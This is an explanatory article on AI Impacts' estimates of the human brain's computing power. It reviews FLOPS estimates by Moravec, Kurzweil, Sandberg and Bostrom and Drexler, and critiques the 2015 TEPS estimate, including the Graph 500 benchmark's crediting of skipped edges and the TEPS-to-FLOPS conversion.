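# AI Impacts' estimates of the human brain's computing power in FLOPS and TEPS

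## Estimates of the brain's computing power before 2015

Since at least the 1970s, forecasters of artificial intelligence have estimated the human brain's computing power, meaning how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an AI Impacts web page that collects these estimates, gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a factor of 10^16. A companion page gives AI Impacts' own estimate, measured in signals passed between neurons.

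AI Impacts is a research project on the likely effects of human-level AI, written for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. By its own account, it grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes, during which the founders noticed how little anyone had written down about AI risk. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, lists comparing brains with supercomputers among the project's work at the time, to help calculate when people would have enough hardware to run something as complex as a brain.

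How much that date matters depends on how much of the difficulty of AI lies in hardware. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) described two extremes. At one extreme, the brain uses easy algorithms, and whoever first assembles enough hardware will need only a little tinkering to build a machine about as good as a brain. At the other, the brain has big algorithmic secrets, and no imaginable amount of hardware can make up for not knowing them. Grace expected the truth to lie somewhere between. On that view, computers as powerful as the brain don't guarantee human-level AI, but it is disproportionately likely to arrive around the time they do.

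### Neurons and operations

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes how they signal. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down a long fiber to the neuron's synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect varies from synapse to synapse and changes with the past activity of both neurons. Neurons also signal through chemicals that diffuse widely and through direct electrical contacts, but most of the estimates below leave those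 signals out.

Computing power is usually measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Some older estimates use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second, where an instruction may do arithmetic or just move a number from one place to another. Using either unit does not assume that the brain does arithmetic. An estimate in FLOPS means that a computer with that arithmetic speed could do what the brain does, given suitable software, enough memory, and connections fast enough to supply the arithmetic units with data. Carlsmith considers the need for memory and fast connections a key limitation, since FLOPS are often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modeling.

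### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers had already learned to do by machine. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does more than catch light. It has about 100 million neurons, and a million of them send fibers to the brain, each carrying a signal about differences of brightness, over space or time, in one patch of the image. In effect the retina makes a million edge and motion detections, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for a comparable detection. From this Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, worked out a figure for the retina and then for the whole brain:

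- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimeters, to the retina's. Grace converted the result from MIPS to FLOPS using an empirical formula that relates the two in real computers. This changed the figure only a little, to about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS.

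Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand or so neurons do together.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold in about 25 years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He first compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and in 1974 he wrote up an estimate of roughly 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers then had machines that ran at 10^6, and his advisor John McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons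 and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

Moravec used the same figure for the retina, 10^9, in both estimates, but changed the rule for scaling from retina to brain. Scaling by neuron count assumes that neurons do about the same amount of work regardless of location or size. Scaling by volume assumes that a cubic millimeter of brain does as much work as a cubic millimeter of retina, so a large neuron counts for more than a small one. The choice of rule matters even more than the tenfold gap between his estimates suggests. In his round numbers from 1998, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count gives only 10^12 (his 10^13 must have rested on different counts), while scaling by volume gives 10^14. Further study of the retina can't settle which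 rule is right, because the question is about the rest of the brain.

Moravec checked his estimate in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It calculated chess moves at a rate equivalent to a computer of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a human. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took the match as support for the extrapolation. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-thirtieth is the value that makes the numbers agree. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one for each MIPS, and computers have tended to have the same ratio. This is also weak support, since Moravec himself attributed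 the ratio in computers to what customers find comfortable to use.

Carlsmith gives estimates of this type less weight than those that start from neurons and synapses. Replicating everything the retina does, rather than only edge and motion detection, would take an uncertain amount of computation, and the retina may not be representative of the brain. Some later neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates, though he considers them even weaker evidence.

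### Kurzweil's two routes

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil took the more common approach of counting connections. In his 1999 book, as Carlsmith reports, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil (1992) had already multiplied the same three numbers in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He used them again in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he called them "conservatively high." He wasn't much worried about their accuracy. He argued that computing power was growing so fast that an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would move his predicted dates by relatively few years.

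The rate of 200 per second is the factor most open to challenge. It corresponds to the five milliseconds that Kurzweil later said a connection needs to reset, so it is a maximum rate, and real neurons are silent most of the time. Carlsmith thinks that many estimates of this kind assume average firing rates that are too high, and he cites a 2010 calculation by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that uses five spikes per second. Replacing 200 with 5 lowers Kurzweil's product to 5 × 10^14, which is five times Moravec's 10^14.

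In a 2005 book, Kurzweil added estimates based on simulations of particular brain regions, an approach closer to Moravec's. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built software that located sounds the way human hearing does. Kurzweil took 10^11 calculations per second as the requirement for doing this at human level, put the regions responsible at a thousandth or more of the brain's neurons, and so reached about 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Both estimates scale up by neuron count, which Moravec had stopped doing. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 as a cautious figure for matching the brain's function. Later forecasts borrowed this figure, which is 10 to 100 times higher than the regional estimates.

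He used a much higher figure, 10^19, for recreating a particular person's mind. He allowed about 1,000 calculations for each signal through a synapse, to capture the complex interactions in a neuron's branches.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, is about recreating a particular brain in software. The idea is to scan the brain in detail and build a model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation, which has all the relevant properties of the system, from a simulation, which has only some. Building an emulation would require a complete description of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.

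How much computing this takes depends on which parts count as relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, and for most of them multiplied the number of things to track by the operations each one needs and by the number of time steps per second. An informal poll at the workshop favored a level somewhere between the first and last of these three:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations for each | Steps per second | FLOPS |
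|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, each with 10 variables | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, each with 100 chemicals | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |

A spiking network treats each neuron as a simple unit that receives and sends spikes. The electrophysiological model divides every neuron into thousands of small compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of a hundred substances in each compartment.

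The arithmetic is rough. The metabolome row's total matches its inputs exactly, and the electrophysiology row's does if one counts compartments and ignores the ten variables. The spiking row's total doesn't match, since, as Carlsmith points out, 10^15 connections × 10 × 10^3 makes 10^19. The report's appendix contains a larger discrepancy. Its row for 10^15 compartments, at 1,200 FLOPS each, comes to 1.2 × 10^18, nearly 10,000 times less than the main table gives for the same number of compartments. The difference is almost exactly the 10,000 time steps per second that the appendix row omits. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable."

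Errors of this size matter less than the choice of level, which separates the top and bottom rows by a factor of ten million. The poll is weak evidence for that choice, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists. Experiments had not settled the choice either. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm *C. elegans*'s only 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

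### Why other people's figures differ

The same appendix collects estimates by other people, a few of which account for most of the spread. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. A 1996 estimate by Malickas multiplied 10^11 neurons by 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and by 100 to 1,000 signals per second, which gave 10^15 to 10^18. That thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses and the signaling rate.

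The highest figures come from counting units smaller than a synapse. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that the brain's processing elements might include its individual proteins, perhaps 10^17 of them, and the appendix gives his total as 10^23 FLOPS. In 2006, the physicist Jack Tuszynski counted the building blocks of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If each block stores information and switches within a nanosecond, the total reaches 10^28, the upper end of the range that AI Impacts later published. Carlsmith reads both sources differently and reports 10^21 for each, which lowers Tuszynski's figure by a factor of ten million.

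### Copying the brain and matching it

Merkle's estimate from the retina and Tuszynski's estimate from microtubules address different questions. One question is how much computation it takes to copy the brain's mechanism part by part. The answer rises with every layer of detail included, until someone shows that the remaining details make no difference. The other question is how much computation it takes to match what the brain does, by any means. Moravec took this second approach, rating a brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behavior.

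Software engineers make the same distinction when they get a new computer to run programs written for an old one. They reproduce the old machine's processor and memory but leave out the electrical behavior of its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that including this behavior would be inefficient and would add little to the functions people care about. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain could be left out in the same way.

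If a working copy of a brain ran on 10^22 FLOPS, that would be enough computing power to do what a brain does, but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only existing one is built of brick. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not how few a better design could use. Paul Christiano suggested to him that for at least some tasks the brain's methods may be close to the most efficient possible, and may occupy most of the brain. If so, copying the brain would take only a little more computing power than matching its performance on those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

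Kurzweil's product of neurons, connections and rate falls between estimates for matching what the brain does and estimates for copying its mechanism. It counts parts of the mechanism but allows only one calculation per signal, which assumes that nearly everything else in the cell can be left out. Forecasting when computers could do human work requires only an estimate of the computing power needed to match what the brain does. The estimates aimed most directly at that, from the retina and from simulated regions, run from 10^12 to 10^15, or 10^16 with Kurzweil's margin. Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels start at 10^18 because they are estimates of the computing power needed to copy the brain.

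## The 2015 estimate in signals between neurons

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (May 2015) estimates the human brain's computing power at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, or traversed edges per second. TEPS counts signals instead of calculations. An edge is a link between two nodes of a network. In the brain, neurons are the nodes and synapses are the edges, so every spike that passes through a synapse counts as one traversed edge.

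### The Graph 500 benchmark

TEPS comes from Graph 500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 2010. The older Top 500 list ranks machines by how fast they do floating-point arithmetic. Many large jobs, such as analyzing a social network, involve little arithmetic but a lot of fetching data from scattered places in memory, and a machine built for physics simulations can be poor at them.

Bader, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, set out the test in the second version of a specification first drafted in 2010. The computer generates a large random network with 16 edges for every node. Since each edge has two ends, the average node has 32 links. The computer shuffles the nodes, so that no program can profit from finding neighbors stored side by side. Then it picks a starting node and runs a breadth-first search: it finds the node's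 neighbors, then the neighbors' neighbors, and so on until it has reached every node it can. For each node it records a "parent," the neighbor through which the search arrived. It does this from 64 starting nodes, and each search gets a score:

TEPS = edges in the part of the network searched ÷ time taken

The search involves essentially no floating-point arithmetic. As Kogge (2016), in *The BFS Kernel*, told students, it tests only memory and networking.

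### Why count signals

AI Impacts suspected that moving information limits large computers and brains more than calculating does. A computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections to keep them all in quick contact. There is good evidence for this limit in computers. According to figures quoted in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Kogge found that on the sparsest problems, a machine whose memory is divided among its nodes needs 10 to 1,000 nodes to match the best machine with a single shared memory.

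The evidence about brains is weaker. AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes into communication, mostly along axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's spikes, and had the impression that these fibers make up much of the brain's mass. The brain would probably have evolved to use those resources elsewhere if communication were not valuable. But even if communication uses 10% of the brain's energy or somewhat more, something else could easily limit the brain more.

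Signals are also easier to count than operations. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and it is fairly clear how much information a spike contains, but nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. AI Impacts added that custom chips can speed up calculation enormously, so forecasts based on ordinary computers come out too late. It expected smaller gains for communication but had not investigated this.

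Finally, AI Impacts wanted a figure relatively independent of the existing estimates in FLOPS. The new estimate does not use Moravec's comparison with the retina. Its method is much closer to Kurzweil's, which multiplied the number of connections by their signaling rate. AI Impacts used two or three times as many connections as Kurzweil but a rate of 0.1 to 2 per second instead of 200, so nearly all the difference between the two estimates comes from the rate. The measurement of computers is more independent, since nobody had previously compared computers with the brain in this way.

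### Counting synapses

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) starts from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Anatomists who counted cells and synapses in thin slices of tissue put it at about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. AI Impacts knew of no convincing estimates for the rest of the brain, so it scaled up by two measures of the neocortex's share of the whole:

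- by volume (80%): 1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.8 × 10^14
- by energy use (44%): 1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 3.2 × 10^14

This range covers only the uncertainty about scaling. The starting figure is also uncertain, since textbooks give from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^14 for the cortex. Applying the same two divisions to those numbers widens the range for the brain to about 0.8 to 5.5 × 10^14. The direct counts agree better than the textbooks do. One study of five young men's brains, which AI Impacts cites elsewhere, found an average of 1.64 × 10^14 in the neocortex, 17% above the figure AI Impacts used.

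Numbers of this kind are generally poorly sourced. McCaslin (2018), who estimated the total length of the brain's wiring for AI Impacts, reported that the textbook figure of 100 billion neurons had no traceable source in primary literature published before the late 2000s. The figure now in common use is 86 billion. This correction doesn't affect the TEPS estimate, which is calculated from the number of synapses, not neurons.

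### How often neurons fire

Popular sources give firing rates anywhere from below 1 to 200 spikes per second, usually without references. AI Impacts relied instead on an argument from energy by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, published in 2003. After each spike, the cell must burn fuel to pump ions back across its membrane. If one knows the fuel available for this and the cost of a spike, one can work out how many spikes the cortex can afford. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) retraces the steps, in molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel:

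- Brain scans of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes 3.4 × 10^21 molecules per minute.
- A drug that disables the ion pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps take 1.7 × 10^21.
- Keeping resting cells at their normal voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
- One spike costs 2.2 × 10^9, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons.

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 60 seconds ÷ (2.2 × 10^9) ÷ (1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

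The fuel left for spikes is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If resting cells used 1.0 × 10^21 molecules instead of 1.3 × 10^21, the remainder would nearly double, and so would the firing rate. AI Impacts also had doubts, mainly about the fuel used per spike, which Lennie scaled up from rats. (Lennie also gives this figure as 2.4 × 10^9 in one place, a small inconsistency.) Other researchers assign spikes a far larger share of the energy than the roughly 11% that Lennie estimates. But even if signaling used all of the cortex's energy, the rate would rise only about eightfold, so AI Impacts concluded that the average cortical neuron is unlikely to fire much more than once per second. Lennie's argument supports this upper limit better than it supports the specific estimate of 0.16 spikes per second.

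To get from the cortex to the whole brain, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. The neocortex fills 80% of the brain but uses 44% of its energy, so the rest must fire faster:

- best estimate: 0.16 × 0.8 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 spikes per second
- high estimate, from 1 spike per second in the cortex: 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.82

This step is weaker than the one before it. Lennie estimated that most of the cortex's energy goes to things other than spikes, so a region's energy use is poor evidence of its firing rate. AI Impacts called the calculation very rough.

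In recordings, neurons in the visual cortex of cats averaged about 3 to 9 spikes per second, and a group of visual neurons in macaques averaged 14 to 18. But experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may be 90% of the total. AI Impacts therefore divided the recorded rates by about ten, which gave 0.3 to 1.8. The agreement with the energy argument is encouraging but loose, because the correction is a round number. AI Impacts settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

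Later work mostly supports higher firing rates within that range. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes a figure of 1.19 × 10^8 ATP per spike in rodents, about a third of the rodent figure behind Lennie's estimate. If human spikes also used about a third as much energy as Lennie assumed, his energy budget would allow 0.5 spikes per second in the cortex instead of 0.16. The same paper gives average firing rates of 1.5 to 4 per second. An average of 4 across the human brain would put the TEPS estimate at 7 to 13 × 10^14, above the top of AI Impacts' range, but rates from recordings are open to the objection about silent neurons.

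### The product, and Sequoia

Multiplying the lower figures together and the higher figures together gives the published range:

- 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS
- 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The high end of the estimate is 36 times the low end, mostly because the firing rates used differ by a factor of 20. With AI Impacts' best estimate of the firing rate, 0.29 per second, the result is 0.5 to 0.9 × 10^14 signals per second.

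The top of the range double-counts the extra energy used by the brain outside the neocortex, which consumes more than its volume would suggest. AI Impacts attributed this excess to extra synapses when estimating the synapse count, and to extra spikes when estimating the firing rate. Either explanation could be right, but each accounts for the whole excess, so the two adjustments should not be multiplied together. Using only one, with the high estimate of 1 spike per second in the cortex, gives a maximum of about 3.2 × 10^14, half the published figure.

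The fastest computer on the Graph 500 list of November 2014 was Sequoia, an IBM Blue Gene/Q machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It scored 23,751 GTEPS, or 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the lower end of the brain's range. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) estimated that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer, but warned that the estimate was "hazy in many ways."

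### What the comparison assumes

AI Impacts stated that its estimate leaves out all communication inside neurons. It reasoned that long distances make communication resource-intensive, and that essentially all long-distance traffic runs between neurons. But the estimate counts a signal to a neighboring neuron the same as one to the far side of the brain, and McCaslin's work suggests that long-range fibers make up only about 20% of the length of the brain's wiring.

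The count also doesn't separate spikes sent from spikes delivered. A spike leaves the neuron once, travels down a branching fiber and arrives at 1,800 to 3,200 synapses on average, and AI Impacts counts each synapse as an edge. At 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, 10^11 neurons send only 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 spikes per second. A computer simulating them could send one message per spike to each processor that holds receiving neurons, and that processor could pass it on locally. AI Impacts interpreted its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing. That is reasonable for deliveries, but the traffic between distant processors could be much smaller.

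The estimate also assumes that following an edge is equivalent to transmitting a spike. A spike might carry more information, because its exact timing can matter. AI Impacts replied that doubling the number of distinguishable moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to its message. One AI Impacts author expected the correction to be less than about a factor of two. Engineers make a similar simplification. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, for example, treats spikes as effectively digital signals. These arguments support the comparison between the signals better than the comparison between how they are processed on arrival. A search program checks whether it has already reached a node, while a simulated neuron has to add up inputs of different strengths.

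The calculation also uses the average firing rate of neurons when it should use the average rate at synapses. The two can differ a lot. Suppose one neuron fires 10 times a second through 10 synapses and another fires once a second through 10,000. Their average rate is 5.5, which multiplied by 10,010 synapses predicts about 55,000 signals per second, but the true number is 10,100. The number of synapses per neuron does vary widely in the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses, while a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can receive signals through 200,000. AI Impacts assumed that the two averages are similar and suggested that someone investigate.

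The granule cells may distort the estimate less than their numbers suggest. AI Impacts took a firing rate for the cortex and adjusted it by volume, rather than averaging over all the brain's neurons, so these tiny cells have little weight in the result. The problem remains within the cortex, where a link between a neuron's firing rate and its number of outgoing synapses would shift the estimate up or down.

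The brain's network also differs in shape from the one Sequoia searched, which had 2.2 trillion nodes and 32 links per node. The brain has about a twentieth as many nodes but 3,600 to 6,400 links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses, and 5 to 9 times as many edges in total. AI Impacts argued that this matters little, because the time for a breadth-first search depends on the number of edges, not how they are distributed. Ten connected nodes with ten links each behave much like one node with about ninety. It also thought that a random network should be a hard case, so the brain would be easier to traverse if its connections are more local. The argument about edges holds for a program that follows every edge, but Sequoia's program did not follow them all.

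### Edges credited but never followed

The obvious way to run a breadth-first search is from the top down, checking all the neighbors of each newly reached node. In the middle of the search, most of these checks are wasted because most of the neighbors have already been reached. *Direction-Optimizing Breadth-First Search* (Beamer, Asanović and Patterson, 2012) combines this method with a bottom-up search, which checks the neighbors of each unreached node only until it finds one in the newest layer. *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (Buluç, Beamer and colleagues, 2017) explains why this takes less work. If ten of a node's neighbors are in the newest layer, a top-down search checks the node ten times, while a bottom-up search can stop at the first of the ten it finds. The program switches to whichever direction takes less work at each stage.

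Graph 500 allows a program to skip edges. The specification by Bader and colleagues allows any search algorithm that produces a correct tree of parents, and the score is the number of edges in the searched part of the network divided by the time. As Kogge points out, that number includes edges the program skips. The rule predates Sequoia's record, since *Compression and Sieve* (2012) gives the same formula. AI Impacts, however, described the benchmark as requiring a computer to send information across every edge.

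The term TEPS makes this mistake easy to make. *SoK* (2024), a critique of graph benchmarks, defines TEPS as the number of edges a system can scan per second. A program that finishes sooner by skipping edges may score lower under that definition, but it scores higher under Graph 500's. *SoK* favors splitting the running time into edges per search, memory requests per edge, and seconds per memory request. A comparison with the brain needs the machine's time per edge, which depends only on the last two, but a Graph 500 score also rises when a program examines fewer edges per search.

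Sequoia's score almost certainly includes skipped edges. Buluç and colleagues report that the team behind the leading Blue Gene program adopted direction optimization. *Traversing trillions of edges in real time* (Checconi and Petrini, 2014) reports that this program reached 15.3 trillion edges per second. Kogge's lecture describes a Blue Gene/Q program that chooses a direction at every step and lists the 23,751 GTEPS among its results.

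Kogge says the saving could be as much as a factor of ten. At that maximum, Sequoia actually examined about 2.4 × 10^12 edges per second, and the brain's range would be 8 to 270 times Sequoia's rate. AI Impacts had concluded that if communication is the bottleneck, existing hardware could probably already perform at the level of a brain, or at least at a thirtieth of it. With the full correction, those figures would fall to about 1/8 and 1/270 of a brain's level.

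A brain simulation could not use the same shortcut. A search can skip a node's remaining edges once it finds one parent, but a neuron combines the signals from all its active synapses, so a simulation that stopped at the first would get the wrong answer. The number of links per node therefore matters after all. *Accelerating Direction-Optimized Breadth First Search on Hybrid Architectures* (2015) notes that the shortcut saves the most work on nodes with many links. On a network as densely connected as the brain, a computer might get an even higher TEPS score while examining an even smaller share of the edges.

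The synaptic event, one simulated spike arriving at one simulated synapse, is a closer match to the brain's activity. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* describes an earlier test in which a board of 48 SpiNNaker chips, designed for simulating networks of neurons, handled over a billion synaptic events per second on about 30 watts. At that rate, handling 18 to 640 trillion events per second would take up to 18,000 to 640,000 boards. However, the energy used per event depends heavily on the network. The earlier test used about 20 nanojoules per event. In the paper's own simulation of a small patch of cortex at full density, SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per event, roughly 300 times as much, and a conventional computer cluster used about the same amount as SpiNNaker.

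## The page of FLOPS estimates and the work that followed it

AI Impacts put much less work into FLOPS than into TEPS. It never studied the brain's FLOPS in detail and has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. *Brain performance in FLOPS* mostly repeats other people's numbers: Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of detail, the table of older estimates from their appendix, and a later estimate by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. AI Impacts did not review the older estimates and warned that some don't look credible even on the surface. The range of 10^12 to 10^28 is therefore the spread of published guesses, not a margin of error around a best estimate.

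An earlier version of the summary gave 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18. Five figures from the literature would produce those numbers: Moravec's estimate as Grace converted it (3 × 10^13), Kurzweil's 10^16, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. The present range also includes the older estimates, so it starts at the bottom of Merkle's retina estimate and ends at Tuszynski's figure for microtubules. The range changed because the list of estimates grew, not because anyone had learned more about the brain, and the list could grow further. Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed level, which tracks the random behavior of single molecules, would take 10^43 FLOPS according to Carlsmith, and in 2018 the neuroscientist Henry Markram put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10^29.

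Three of the five figures behind the old median come from one report, by Sandberg and Bostrom, which estimates the computing power needed for three different models rather than estimating the same quantity three times. The median therefore does not show that the true figure is as likely to be above 10^18 as below it. If the report had included only the spiking network, the median would have been 10^16.

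Estimates that look separate can also share an assumption. Carlsmith lists nine authors who multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate and treated each signal as a unit of computation. Their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they used different synapse counts and firing rates. If that way of counting is wrong, all nine estimates are unreliable, and a tenth estimate made the same way would move the median without adding much evidence. Even so, people treat the spread as a finding. *Structural estimates of human computation* describes a range of 10^13 to 10^28 as the academic consensus. It is a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the forum LessWrong, and its own estimate is 10^18 to 9 × 10^19.

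### Converting TEPS to FLOPS

AI Impacts did produce one of the FLOPS figures itself, by converting its TEPS estimate. For AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, it took the top eight computers on Graph 500 and looked up their speeds on the Top 500. Many of them had used only some of their processor cores for the graph search, so AI Impacts scaled down their FLOPS to match. This matters a lot for China's Tianhe-2, which used 6% of its cores and would otherwise have had a ratio about 16 times lower. After the correction, the machines delivered around 1 to 2 GTEPS for each TFLOPS (10^12 FLOPS), with a median of 1.9. Applying that ratio to the brain gives:

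- 0.18 × 10^5 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 9,500 TFLOPS, or 0.95 × 10^16 FLOPS
- 6.4 × 10^5 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 337,000 TFLOPS, or 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS

AI Impacts rounds the lower figure down to 0.9 × 10^16. It also quotes the mean ratio, 1.7, in the text, although it uses the median in the calculation. With the mean, the range would be 1.1 to 37.6 × 10^16, so the slip makes little difference to the result.

The assumption that brains have the same ratio as computers matters much more, and AI Impacts had not investigated it. The eight machines had similar ratios, but this is weak evidence that the ratio is stable even among computers, because IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list.

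Newer machines have different ratios. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku scores 204,068 GTEPS on Graph500's June 2025 list, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts it at 442 petaflops, or 442,000 TFLOPS, which gives 0.46 GTEPS per TFLOPS. Fugaku used nearly all its cores for the search, so adjusting for the unused cores would barely change the ratio. The American machine Frontier runs at more than 10^18 FLOPS but scores only 29,655 GTEPS, a ratio below 0.03.

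The ratio also depends on how one measures FLOPS. The Top 500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a dense system of equations, which suits their arithmetic units. A companion test, HPCG, uses a system in which most of the entries are zero, so the machine spends much more of its time fetching data. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), Fugaku manages 16 petaflops, less than 4% of its speed on the main test. Each choice of ratio gives a different brain:

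| Source of the ratio | GTEPS per TFLOPS | Operations per edge | Brain's FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight machines | 1.9 | 530 | 9.5 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku, main test | 0.46 | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku, HPCG | 12.8 | 78 | 1.4 × 10^15 to 5.0 × 10^16 |
| Frontier, main test | below 0.03 | over 33,000 | from over 6 × 10^17 to over 2 × 10^19 |

As the third column shows, AI Impacts' ratio allots about 530 operations to every signal that passes through a synapse. That number is how much arithmetic the eight computers could have done in the time they took per edge, not a measurement of synapses, and a breadth-first search uses almost none of that arithmetic. Adding arithmetic units to a machine without improving its network therefore raises the brain's converted FLOPS. Skipped edges also distort the conversion. If a machine examines only a tenth of the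 edges in its score, its true ratio of TEPS to FLOPS is a tenth as high, and the FLOPS figure for the brain should be ten times higher.

The conversion isn't very informative, because there is no particular reason to think that the brain balances calculation and communication the way computers do. Even among computers, that balance has changed within a decade.

### Drexler's comparison of tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that a computer running at one petaflops, or 10^15 FLOPS, exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Like Moravec, he started from tasks that machines can do. By then neural networks could do substantial human tasks, such as recognizing speech, classifying images and translating text. Drexler divided the computing power each system needs by the share of the brain he thought a person uses for the same task.

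His speech example uses Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that could transcribe clear speech about as well as people. It needs roughly 10^9 FLOPS to keep up with one speaker. Drexler put the parts of the cortex involved in hearing and understanding speech at more than 1% of the brain, and supposed that transcription takes a tenth of that, or a thousandth of the brain:

10^9 FLOPS ÷ 0.001 = 10^12 FLOPS

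Carlsmith reports that Drexler's comparisons put a petaflops machine at 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which implies 10^12 to 10^14 FLOPS for the brain.

The weak point is the assumption that a person uses a thousandth of the brain to transcribe speech. Nobody has measured this share, and it isn't clear that anyone could. The same tissue may also recognize the speaker, pick up sarcasm and learn new words, so no boundary separates the neurons that do what Deep Speech 2 does from the rest. The system also did worse than people on noisy recordings, and nobody knows how much more computation it would have needed to match them.

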